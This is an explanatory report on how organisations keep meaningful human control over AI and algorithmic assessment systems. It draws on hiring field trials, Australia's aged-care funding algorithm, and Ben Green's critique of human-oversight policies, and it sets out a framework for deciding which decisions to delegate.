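# Keeping human control over AI assessment systems in organisations

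## What AI assessment systems decide, and what it means to control them

An AI assessment system is software that evaluates a person, a proposal or a case and outputs a score, rank, label or recommendation for use in a decision. Employers use these systems to sift job applications, universities to score admission essays, and public agencies to work out how much support a claimant will get. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the provider is the one that built it. The person assessed is the applicant, worker, member or claimant whom the decision concerns.

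Many deployers formally leave the final decision to a person. Whether a person makes that decision in practice depends on routine details, such as where someone set a cut-off and whether the person who opens a file may change the result.

The decisions fall into three kinds. A *membership decision* determines who enters, stays in, advances in or leaves an organisation, such as through hiring, admission, dismissal or the closing of an account. For example, applicants to Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, each write four short essays. Two people scored every essay until the autumn of 2025, when an AI model replaced one of them (Fortune, 2025). The university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric. Admissions staff still decide who is admitted.

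A *rule decision* sets the criteria, weights and cut-offs for judging later cases. Virginia Tech made one when it introduced the model. Under the old process, a third person read an essay if the two human scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a second person now reads an essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points. Staff chose that threshold without discussing any particular applicant, and it applies to every applicant's essays.

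An *allocation decision* determines who receives money, work, time, benefits or services. Australia's Support at Home programme, which pays for care that lets older people stay at home, has made such decisions by algorithm since November 2025. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels. The Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that the levels range from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year and that a one-level error costs between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. The health department insists that the algorithm is a rule-based process and not AI, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025). That distinction may matter in law, but it changes little for the assessor,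 who cannot alter the result the software produces.

### How widely organisations use them

The best figures on how widely these systems are used come from the workplace. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software that carries out or supports a manager's tasks. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

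These figures are high because the definition is broad. The OECD asked about 15 uses, including scheduling work and tracking working time, and counted a firm as an adopter if it used a tool for any one of them, whether or not the tool contained AI. Tools that evaluate workers are closer to what this report means by assessment. In the four European countries 35% of firms had one, compared with 11% in Japan, while American firms used them about as often as every other type. Across all countries, more firms used such tools to reward good performance (23%) than to punish poor performance (14%).

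Workers report much less of this than managers do. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, surveyed people of working age in every EU member state in 2024 and 2025. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that algorithmic systems allocate work schedules for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. The survey behind *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, gives 16% for tasks but only 10% for working times. The scheduling figures differ by more than a factor of two, probably because the surveys worded nearly the same question differently, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on either. Part of the gap between managers and workers arises because managers report on the whole firm, while workers report only on their own jobs.

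The share of enterprises using AI of any kind, for any purpose, rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. None of these counts covers university admissions or foundation grants.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) concluded that most current tools assist managers and do not fully automate decisions. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked more closely at hiring and was less sure. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, ICO staff talked to more than 30 employers, most of whom believed that their tools only supported decisions. The ICO judged that many of them were probably letting the tools' output stand as the decision. The employers had volunteered, so they are not a representative sample, but the finding raises a doubt about every survey in which organisations describe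 their own tools as advisory.

### From score to decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) usefully distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which busy organisations tend to blur. The hiring platform pymetrics is the best-documented case, because Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

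An applicant plays 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics built to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of processing. A model converts the record of play into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it becomes "do not recommend", so applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite recommendations even though the model scores them almost the same. On average, 41.8% of applications get "do not recommend". People at the employer then choose whom to interview, and the effect on the applicant follows from that choice.

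Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so the lower pile holds roughly a thousand people. Bommasani and colleagues consider it infeasible for staff to read every application at that volume, and they treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, which is an inference about how employers used the label. Some clients also preferred three colours or five tiers to a single cutoff. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone reviewed all the applications in the lower pile.

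The employer had influenced the result much earlier. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played its games from how random people in its database played them. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees. That choice was a rule decision, though it may well have looked like paperwork.

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes the same path and warns that an employer may reject a low scorer before any recruiter can review the application. A ranking can have the same effect without a fixed cut-off. If staff read from the top of the list and stop once they have enough good candidates, nobody reviews the remaining applications, and a person's chances depend on who else applied. The ICO's *Key findings* include a company with around 10,000 applications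 for 100 roles. A recruiter there who read only the 500 top-ranked applications would leave about 9,500 unopened.

A person may approve an AI system's decision without adding any human judgement. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every score and answer, and her training has taught her to review them all, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although the green candidates in the same process got a human judgement.

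Yes-or-no screening questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", are a more debatable case. For example, the software immediately rejects an applicant who doesn't have the right to work in the country. The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the software only applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. But someone chose the question, and a badly chosen one would exclude people just as surely as a bad score.

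### An invented association

In this invented example, a professional association receives 10,000 membership applications a year. Its AI tool assesses each one and would admit 6,000 applicants and refuse 4,000. The tool also scores grant proposals, and a committee sets the criteria, so the association makes all three kinds of decision. Measured against the association's own criteria, the tool is wrong in 8% of membership cases.

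| | Tool would admit | Tool would refuse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant meets the criteria | 5,600 | 400 | 6,000 |
| Applicant does not meet them | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

One in ten refusals and one in fifteen admissions are wrong. In daily business, the association sees only the bottom row. To fill in the rest, someone has to work out the right answers without relying on the tool. Some of the 400 people the tool wrongly refuses will complain, but the 400 it wrongly admits have no reason to, so complaints reveal at most half of the errors.

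A *reviewer* is a person who examines the tool's output on a case and may change the result. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to depart from the tool's recommendation. Two rates describe how well reviewers perform. The *catch rate* is the share of the 800 wrong outputs that they correct. The *wrong reversal rate* is the share of the 9,200 right outputs that they change to wrong ones. Because that group is so large, a rate of 1% would create 92 new errors.

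### Who decides on paper, and who decides in practice

People can have three roles in overseeing the tool. A *human in the loop* approves each case, which at the association means about 40 applications every working day. A *human on the loop* lets results take effect, monitors them, and steps in on exceptions such as borderline scores. A *human over the loop* sets the goals and reviews overall results, as the committee would if it looked at refusal rates every quarter. These labels describe a person's role but not how much influence they have on the results; the manager with the red candidates, for example, was in the loop.

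The economics of organisations distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, actual influence over what is decided. In Australian aged care, humans have the first but little of the second. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), human delegates decide each older person's funding level under the Aged Care Act, but they must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. In practice, the algorithm's result stands. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the point of the assessors was if they could not override it.

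Australia's disability insurance scheme, the NDIS, has made a similar promise. Its *a new way of planning* assures participants that trained staff, "real people", will always approve support plans. Guardian Australia (2025) reported from an internal briefing that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Both statements can be true, since staff could approve plans without being able to change them.

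Software can gain real authority without anyone intending it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) points out that authority can attach to a machine's outputs through delegation and organisational rules, even where the system has no understanding of its role. Software can also gain authority through habit. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, so a reviewer who is free to override any result may rarely do so. Lawyers address this gap between formal and actual control with the idea of *meaningful human involvement*, which requires that a person be able to influence the outcome, not merely confirm it.

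*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and to answer for it if it was wrong. The OECD found that the most common concern among managers who use algorithmic management was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), followed by being unable to follow the tool's logic (27%).

### The four parts of control

To control an assessment system, an organisation must be able to notice when results go wrong, understand how they come about, change them, and stop using the system. *Loss of control*, in this organisational sense, means that it can no longer notice, understand, change or stop what the system in effect decides. Writers on AI safety often use the phrase for an AI that escapes its operators, but an organisation can lose control even when the software works exactly as its provider intended.

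The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal administration, published an investigation of the aged-care tool on 26 October 2026, and his findings concern most of these abilities. On noticing errors, the French news site SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Complaints come only from people who suspect an error, so an organisation needs its own checks to find the errors nobody suspects. It can use *seeded cases*, which are test cases with a known right answer placed among the real ones.

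Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the Ombudsman as saying that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and perhaps still does not. The history of the override partly supports him. The Medical Republic reported that the government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, but according to HelloCare, a May 2025 guide for assessors still allowed them to adjust the tool's results.

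Assessors, who meet the claimants, cannot now change a result even when they consider it clinically wrong. The government can still change results by amending the rules. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A Senate committee wants the law to permit overrides at the point of assessment, as HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports.

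SocialMag notes that the Ombudsman did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right. Control is separate from accuracy. The invented association could run a tool that was right in 99% of cases and still have no control over it, if nobody there would notice its accuracy dropping to 90%.

Stopping an AI assessment system takes more than switching off the software. In the Australian case, the delegates would still have a duty to follow the prescribed method, so somebody would first have to change the rules. No law prevents the association from stopping its tool, but the 10,000 applications would keep arriving, so it could stop only if it still had people who knew how to judge them.

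## Reasons for leaving the final decision with people

Keeping staff who can judge applications without the tool costs money, and the invented association could save most of it by making the tool's results final. There are five main arguments for keeping these staff. People know facts about a case that the tool lacks. Someone must be answerable for the result. The organisation owes the people it judges reasons and a hearing. It must be able to change its own aims. And people accept human decisions more readily than automated ones.

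The claims about knowledge and acceptance are empirical, and researchers have tested both on real job applicants. The other three claims are mostly about what an organisation owes to others or must keep for itself. A trial cannot refute them outright, but it can show that a particular arrangement fails to deliver what they require.

### What people know and the system does not

The argument from knowledge assumes that some facts relevant to a case never reach the system, that the person deciding knows them, and that she uses them well enough to fix more mistakes than she adds. Suppose an applicant to the association trained abroad under a scheme that the application form doesn't list. A membership officer who knows the scheme can recognise that the applicant qualifies when the tool cannot.

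It is plausible that systems miss such facts. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a survey in which 88% of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany agreed that hiring processes screen out qualified candidates whose résumés do not match the job description exactly. It is much less certain that people use their extra knowledge well.

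*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), a classic field study that predates today's AI, examined 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned only whether an applicant had scored in the highest, middle or lowest group, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The firms encouraged managers to consider the result but left the final decision to them. Relying on the test increased new hires' average time in the job by about 15%.

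Hoffman and colleagues then looked at the exceptions, where a manager passed over a high scorer for a low scorer. Among managers facing similar applicants, those who appeared to make more exceptions got worse hires on average, judged by how long the hires stayed. If managers usually made exceptions because they knew something that the test missed, their hires should have been at least as good as everyone else's. Length of stay is a narrow measure, since a manager might sensibly prefer a fast worker who leaves after a year to a slow one who remains. An average can also hide some very good exceptions. Still, given this finding, the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes that overrides improve decisions.

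Later trials used actual AI. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared recruiters with a widely used commercial tool on the same interviews. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and analysed 1,019 interviews in which applicants had recorded answers to five standard questions. The tool scored only the transcripts. Four experienced recruiters applied the same criteria to the recordings, so they could also hear the applicants and, in the video interviews, see them.

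About a year later, the researchers found around 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. Both were weak predictors. The AI score on its own accounted for 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' score accounted for 0.6%.

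Putting both scores into one model tests the argument from knowledge more strictly. If the recruiters had picked up something that the tool missed, their scores should have improved the prediction. Instead, their figure dropped to 0.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the AI's stayed at 6.8, though the difference between those two figures is only marginally significant. A CV score from a separate screening program added about five points alongside the other two, so in this trial a new source of information improved the prediction more than a second assessor did.

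Avery and colleagues also found possible reasons why the recruiters did worse. A recruiter's score for the first answer largely determined the scores for the other four, and scores given late in the day were less predictive than those given early. But the recruiters could not ask a follow-up question or ring a former employer, so the trial tested their skill as trained listeners more than their local knowledge. It also measured success anywhere in the labour market, which is different from doing a particular job well. The researchers compared scores and do not report in their main text who made the final hiring decisions.

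An earlier trial came closer to how an association would use an advisory tool, because people made every assessment and the AI could only inform them, although the outcome was again a score and not a hire. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, asked people who hire for technology firms to assess applicants for a web-developer job, and randomly varied whether they saw the AI's scores. Without those scores, the assessors marked women substantially lower than men when names revealed the applicants' gender, and about equally when the researchers hid the names. Showing the AI scores removed the gap even with the names visible. This result is awkward for the argument that people should decide because they have extra facts, since one of those facts was the applicant's name, and the assessors marked men and women more equally without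 it.

The largest trial, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), tested the use of AI to gather information. It took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large foreign companies. The firm received 70,884 applications for 48 postings. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer, and applicants knew this. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems.

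Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of the applicants they had interviewed themselves and 9.73% of those the AI had interviewed, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no fall in the productivity of the people hired. The firm's recruiters had predicted the AI would do worse.

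These results give no sign that talking to an applicant helped recruiters more than reviewing somebody else's conversation. They do not support handing the final decision to AI, because no applicant in the trial faced an AI decision. They also come from one firm, one country and one kind of job, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. The AI still affected how people decided, because recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when the AI had done the interview.

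None of this field evidence shows that people who overrule the system after reading the same file tend to be right. The argument from knowledge is more plausible for someone who has information the system lacks. Australia's aged-care assessors have such information, although they cannot override the algorithm. At the association, an officer who telephones the applicant with the foreign qualification has better grounds for overruling the tool than one who rereads her form.

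### Who answers for the result

One argument that a person must make the final decision is that someone should be accountable when an organisation wrongly refuses an applicant, and software cannot be, because it has no job to lose and no duty to the applicant. This argument holds only if the person who signs off on the decision had enough control over the result to be fairly held accountable for it.

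For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. They allow or guide the use of algorithms in government on the understanding that a person oversees the individual decisions. This oversight protects people only if overseers can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

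A policy of human oversight also gives a false sense of security. Once a law treats a human overseer as the safeguard, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool and point to the overseer when critics object. When harm results, the vendor and the agency can blame the low-level employee who approved the case.

The association could do this without meaning to. A membership officer with 40 applications a day has about 12 minutes for each if she does nothing else. If she confirms a wrong refusal, her name is on the letter, even though a committee chose the tool and set the cut-off. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green similarly told the *Financial Times* that the people overseeing bans on Gmail accounts, which are also membership decisions, have many cases and a tight schedule.

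Green proposes that the main safeguard should come from institutions before they adopt an algorithm, rather than from individual overseers when decisions are made. He does not want governments to ban algorithms or to let them run without oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be part of the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human overseer. The agency would also need evidence that the planned form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

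For the association, this would mean testing the tool and its reviewers together on old applications whose right answers it already knows, then putting the results to a vote before using the tool on a live case. The vote is the difficult part, because Green wrote about governments, where most of the people an algorithm assesses are also citizens with a say. The association's members would be voting on a tool that assesses non-members, and some might be happy with one that rejects too many applicants. An employer's applicants have no vote. So the demand for evidence applies to private organisations much better than the demand for democratic approval.

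Later writers have tended to accept Green's account of the problem but disagree about the solution. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend that account in *Humanwashing*. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safe without showing what the human does or whether it helps. Wilson and colleagues note that laws which exempt systems with a human role give organisations a reason to claim one. They still think people and machines can complement each other, provided designers work out who takes part, what those people can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in has any effect.

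A more practical answer is that overseers fail partly because of the conditions organisations give them. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents from an American research institute, advises deployers not to assign oversight without also providing the time, training, authority and expertise needed to intervene meaningfully. If poor conditions are partly to blame, Green's evidence reflects badly designed jobs as much as human limits. But the recommendation is not evidence that better conditions would close the gap, and Green's rule would require the organisation to show that they would.

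Green's critique also weakens some reasons for human control more than others. It most weakens the argument that reviewers provide quality control. It leaves room for someone to answer for the result, but shows that the final reviewer is often the wrong person. A better candidate is whoever chose the system, can change its settings and can switch it off. The need for accountability therefore supports giving every system a named owner with real authority over it, but it is a rather weak argument for having a person sign each decision.

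### Reasons and a hearing

Suppose the association refuses an applicant and she believes it has misread her record. On this argument, she has a claim to know why and to put her side to someone who can change the result. She has this claim even if she turns out not to qualify, because she has still been treated badly if nobody would listen.

Final decisions should stay with people because someone needs the authority to decide when a case falls outside the rules. Green describes how judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals must treat everyone alike by following rules, but must also respond to circumstances that the rules did not foresee. No formula settles how much of each is right. An algorithm applies decision rules fixed in advance, so somebody else has to make that judgement. This is a stronger argument than one based on what software cannot do in conversation.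 Current AI can explain a result fluently and take in a reply, and the voice agent in the Philippines held tens of thousands of interviews.

Green draws on philosophical work which holds that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. He also accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. Discretion allows for mercy, but also for bias and arbitrary treatment, as the hiring assessors showed when they could see applicants' names. An organisation that offers hearings therefore has to monitor the people who hold them.

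A hearing also does not require a person to decide every case. Applicants the tool would admit do not need a hearing, and some of those it would refuse will accept the result. The association could meet the claim by giving each refused applicant usable reasons and access to a person who can reverse the refusal. This would cost much less than reviewing 10,000 files.

Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that procedures for challenging an automated decision usually treat the criterion as settled. The applicant can argue that she meets the criterion, but not that it is a poor one.

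### Changing the organisation's aims

An assessment system works towards a measurable proxy for what the organisation wants. Ji describes how need becomes a predicted cost, merit a score, and opportunity an eligibility threshold. Each substitution involves a choice about values that is easy to mistake for a fact once the system is running. Ji is concerned that people and groups may become less able to form and revise their own goals when a system presents those goals as given. This concern also applies fairly readily to organisations.

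One argument for leaving the final decision with people is that an organisation's goals change over time and were probably never entirely clear. An AI system measures success by its target, so it cannot detect when that target is out of date. People therefore need to keep the authority to change the target, and to know enough about actual cases to see when it needs changing.

In the Monash trial, men made up 59% of the applicants in the comparison, 62.9% of the top tenth by the recruiters' scores and 42.2% of the top tenth by the AI's scores. Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented applicants made up 30.0% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42.0% of the AI's. An employer who switched from one method to the other would change who is selected, perhaps without anyone having decided to. The AI's better predictions are a reason to use it, but they don't determine what sort of workforce the employer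 should want.

The tool in that trial was trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated for qualities such as adaptability and composure. An employer that later valued another quality, such as a willingness to disagree with the boss, would get no warning that the scores did not measure it.

Suppose an association decides to welcome practitioners from a neighbouring field. An AI tool trained on past members will give them lower scores, which is correct under the old criteria. An officer who reads the applications will probably notice that good candidates are failing. A committee that sees only quarterly totals may not, and after some years without reading applications it may no longer know what to look for.

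This argument requires that people make the decisions about rules and that some of them regularly read individual cases. It gives little reason for a person to approve each case.

### Whether people accept the decision

If applicants distrust automated decisions, strong candidates may not apply and rejected ones may contest the result. An organisation might therefore keep a human decision-maker even if that person did not make decisions more accurate. The evidence on how applicants react is mixed.

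The clearest support comes from a conjoint experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two invented hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, a human alternative from the start or an independent bias audit.

| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance that a job seeker chooses it (percentage points) |
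| --- | --- |
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

These job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. Wang and colleagues cite other surveys with broadly similar results. In one by Lavanchy and colleagues (2023), applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring with human involvement, even when both performed equally well. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions.

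When applicants in the Philippine trial were offered a choice, however, 78% picked the AI interviewer, Jabarian and Henkel report. Applicants in the AI group accepted offers at about the same rate as the others and were about as satisfied, and 3.30% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those who spoke to a human. But 5% ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine. All the applicants knew that a person would make the decision, so their choice shows that they were comfortable being interviewed by AI but is very little evidence of how they would feel about being rejected by it.

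Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci told some of the 726 applicants for a web-developer job that AI would assess their written answers, and told the rest that a hiring team would. With a hiring team, 51.6% of women and 60.4% of men completed the application. With AI, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. In a separate survey of 129 technology workers, women expected less bias from AI than from people, while men expected about the same from both, which may explain the difference.

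That result did not reappear in the larger Monash trial, in which Avery and colleagues again told applicants who would assess them. AI assessment lowered completion by three percentage points, which could be chance, and the effect was much the same for women and men. The format of the interview mattered far more. When the interview was recorded with no interviewer present, 40% of applicants completed it, whereas 68% turned up for a live one, and 85% of a group with no interview confirmed that they were still interested. In the hiring trials of *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of invited applicants completed an AI interview, but it took 30 to 40 minutes, which alone might explain the figure.

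Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. People who compare imaginary systems can insist on a human without giving anything up, while a real applicant weighs convenience, the length of the queue and her past experience of human interviewers. The role of the human matters too. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment on lending by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in which adding a human supervisor did not make the process seem fairer. They suggest that people may care about who decides rather than who supervises. People say in surveys that they accept human decisions more readily, but it is unproven that they act this way.

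### Liking a procedure and its legitimacy

Even firm evidence that people accept a procedure would not show that it is legitimate. A procedure is legitimate if the organisation has the right to decide in that way, which means that it acts within its authority, can justify its criteria and gives people a real means of challenge. People may still dislike a procedure that meets these conditions.

People may go along with a procedure they think is illegitimate. Wang and colleagues asked their job seekers whether AI hiring was legitimate and whether they would apply to employers that use it. On a five-point scale, legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply 3.24, and 7.8% of respondents doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply. Someone who needs a job cannot be choosy about how employers select. A steady flow of applications is therefore weak evidence that applicants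 think the association treats them properly.

People may also like a procedure that doesn't benefit them. Wang and colleagues cite research from 1990 by Lind and colleagues, who found that a chance to speak makes a decision seem fairer even when people speak too late to change it. An organisation could exploit this by offering hearings that never change a result, which would raise satisfaction without helping the refused applicants.

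In the conjoint experiment, job seekers preferred a system in which AI suggests and a human decides to one in which AI screens first and a human chooses among the remaining candidates, but only by three points. The difference matters greatly to an applicant the AI would reject, because a human sees her application only in the first system. If applicants barely notice this difference, their approval is a poor guide to whether human review protects them.

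### If the system becomes more accurate than people

Greater accuracy weakens the argument from knowledge more than the others. If reviewers correct half of the 800 errors made by the association's present tool and wrongly reverse 2% of its 9,200 right results, they fix 400 cases and spoil 184, a net gain of 216. If a better tool is wrong in only 200 cases and the reviewers perform at the same rates, they fix 100 cases and spoil 196, so the association would make fewer mistakes without them. The general pattern may be even worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that combining people with AI lowered performance where the AI was better than the people.

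The argument for leaving the final decision with people holds only in unusual cases, where the reviewer has a fact that the system lacks. Those cases will still occur, but it would make more sense to look for them than to have someone review everything.

The other reasons do not depend on people being more accurate than the tool. If a tool that is right 98% of the time wrongly refuses an applicant, its overall accuracy does not help that applicant, and somebody still has to answer for the refusal. Controlling the tool's aims also becomes more important as it becomes more accurate, because accuracy is always measured against some criterion, and a tool that follows an outdated criterion more closely does more damage.

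Acceptance may also remain a reason to leave the final decision with people as AI systems improve. In the conjoint experiment, people favoured human involvement about as strongly when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 20%, and somewhat less strongly at 30%. The value they placed on being able to appeal also stayed steady as errors rose. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake, although respondents may have doubted that appeals work in a bad system. The experiment did not test error rates below 10%.

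| Reason | With a system more accurate than people | Decisions it covers best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People know facts the system lacks | Holds only for unusual cases | Membership and allocation decisions, if the decision-maker has met or questioned the person |
| Someone must be answerable | Holds, mainly for whoever controls the system | Rule and allocation decisions |
| The organisation owes reasons and a hearing | Holds | Membership decisions, and allocation of things people depend on |
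| The organisation must be able to change its aims | Becomes stronger | Rule decisions |
| People accept human decisions more readily | Unknown for very accurate systems | Membership decisions, where nearly all the evidence comes from hiring |

The case for human control is strongest for decisions about rules, where it also takes the least effort. A committee that sets the criteria and the cut-off makes only a handful of decisions a year, so it can take its time over them, and it can fairly answer for the thousands of results that follow. Individual hearings have no obvious place in this process, though the committee could consult the people its rules will affect.

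In membership decisions, a person's claim to a hearing is strongest when she already has a relationship with the organisation. Dismissing a worker or expelling a member takes away something she has built her plans around. A first-time applicant has less at stake, unless the association controls entry to the profession, since a refusal can then close off a career.

The case for having a person decide varies most among allocation decisions. An older person whose care package is set one level too low has a strong claim to be heard by someone who has seen how she lives. A researcher who loses a grant to a better proposal had no prior claim to the money. The grant committee owes her defensible criteria, honestly applied, and a correction if it scored the wrong file.

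## Choosing which decisions to delegate

The association's membership officers and its grant committee use the same tool, but the reasons for human control are stronger for some of their decisions than for others. An organisation therefore has to choose how much to leave to AI for each decision, because a single policy for the whole system will be wrong for some of them. It does this by listing the decisions, rating them, and picking one of four arrangements for each.

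### Listing and rating the decisions

The list should include choices that nobody thinks of as decisions. One way to find them is to work backwards from a refused application, noting every point at which a different choice would have changed the result. At the association, this turns up the refusal itself, the cut-off score, the past applications the provider used to train the tool, and the order in which officers open files. It may also turn up a default that somebody chose, such as the 14 days an applicant has to upload a missing certificate before the application lapses.

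The association then rates each decision on harm, reversibility, ease of checking and volume. Harm includes the effects of a wrong result on anyone, including the clients of an incompetent member. Ease of checking means how quickly and cheaply someone could discover a wrong result. A missing signature is obvious within a minute, but it may take three years to see that a grant was badly chosen. Volume matters because a person can handle only so many files. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of a manager's span of control and asks how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. The same question applies to the number of files one person can oversee.

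The association may be able to correct a single result, but it may also want to take the whole task back from the software. This second kind of reversibility is easy to overlook. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make the delegation hard to revoke.

A committee can choose from four arrangements. In full delegation, which is available only where the law permits it, a human is over the loop. In exception handling, a human is on the loop, and in case-by-case review, a human is in the loop. The fourth arrangement uses no AI, so people judge without seeing any output. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes recent research as treating decision authority as a continuum between people and machines. That is surely right, but a committee needs a few fixed options to vote on.

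For the association, the result might look like this.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Cases a year | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the application complete? | Low | Yes, within days | Yes | 10,000 | Full delegation |
| Admit an applicant | Usually modest | At some cost | Partly | 6,000 | Exception handling |
| Refuse an applicant | High if membership opens the profession | On appeal, after a delay | Partly | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
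| Score a grant proposal | Moderate | Not once the grantee has spent the money | No | 300 | Case-by-case review |
| Expel a member | High | Barely, since the reputation suffers | No | 20 | No AI |
| Set the cut-off | High, across all cases | For future cases only | Only by testing | 1 or 2 | Committee vote |

Low harm, easy checking and high volume generally favour delegation, while severe harm and low volume favour people working alone. Cases in between are harder to decide. Organisations tend to assign a reviewer to any decision that looks serious, but this helps only if the reviewer improves the results. People working alone also make mistakes, and the association should know how many before it treats avoiding AI as the safer choice.

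### Whoever has the information tends to decide

Case-by-case review gives a person the right to decide, but she may still end up approving whatever the tool proposes. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, using a model of human organisations. A principal, such as a chief executive, and an agent, such as a division manager, are choosing one project from several that look alike at first. Each can put effort into investigating, and each then learns either everything about the projects or nothing. At least one project is so bad that someone who has learned nothing would rather choose no project than pick at random.

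In this model, the principal has formal authority and can always overrule the agent. If she has learned the facts, she picks the project that suits her best. If only the agent has learned them, she approves his proposal, because his favourite is probably tolerable for her and her own guess might be a disaster. The agent then has real authority. Her rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance, so telling her to be more conscientious would not address the cause.

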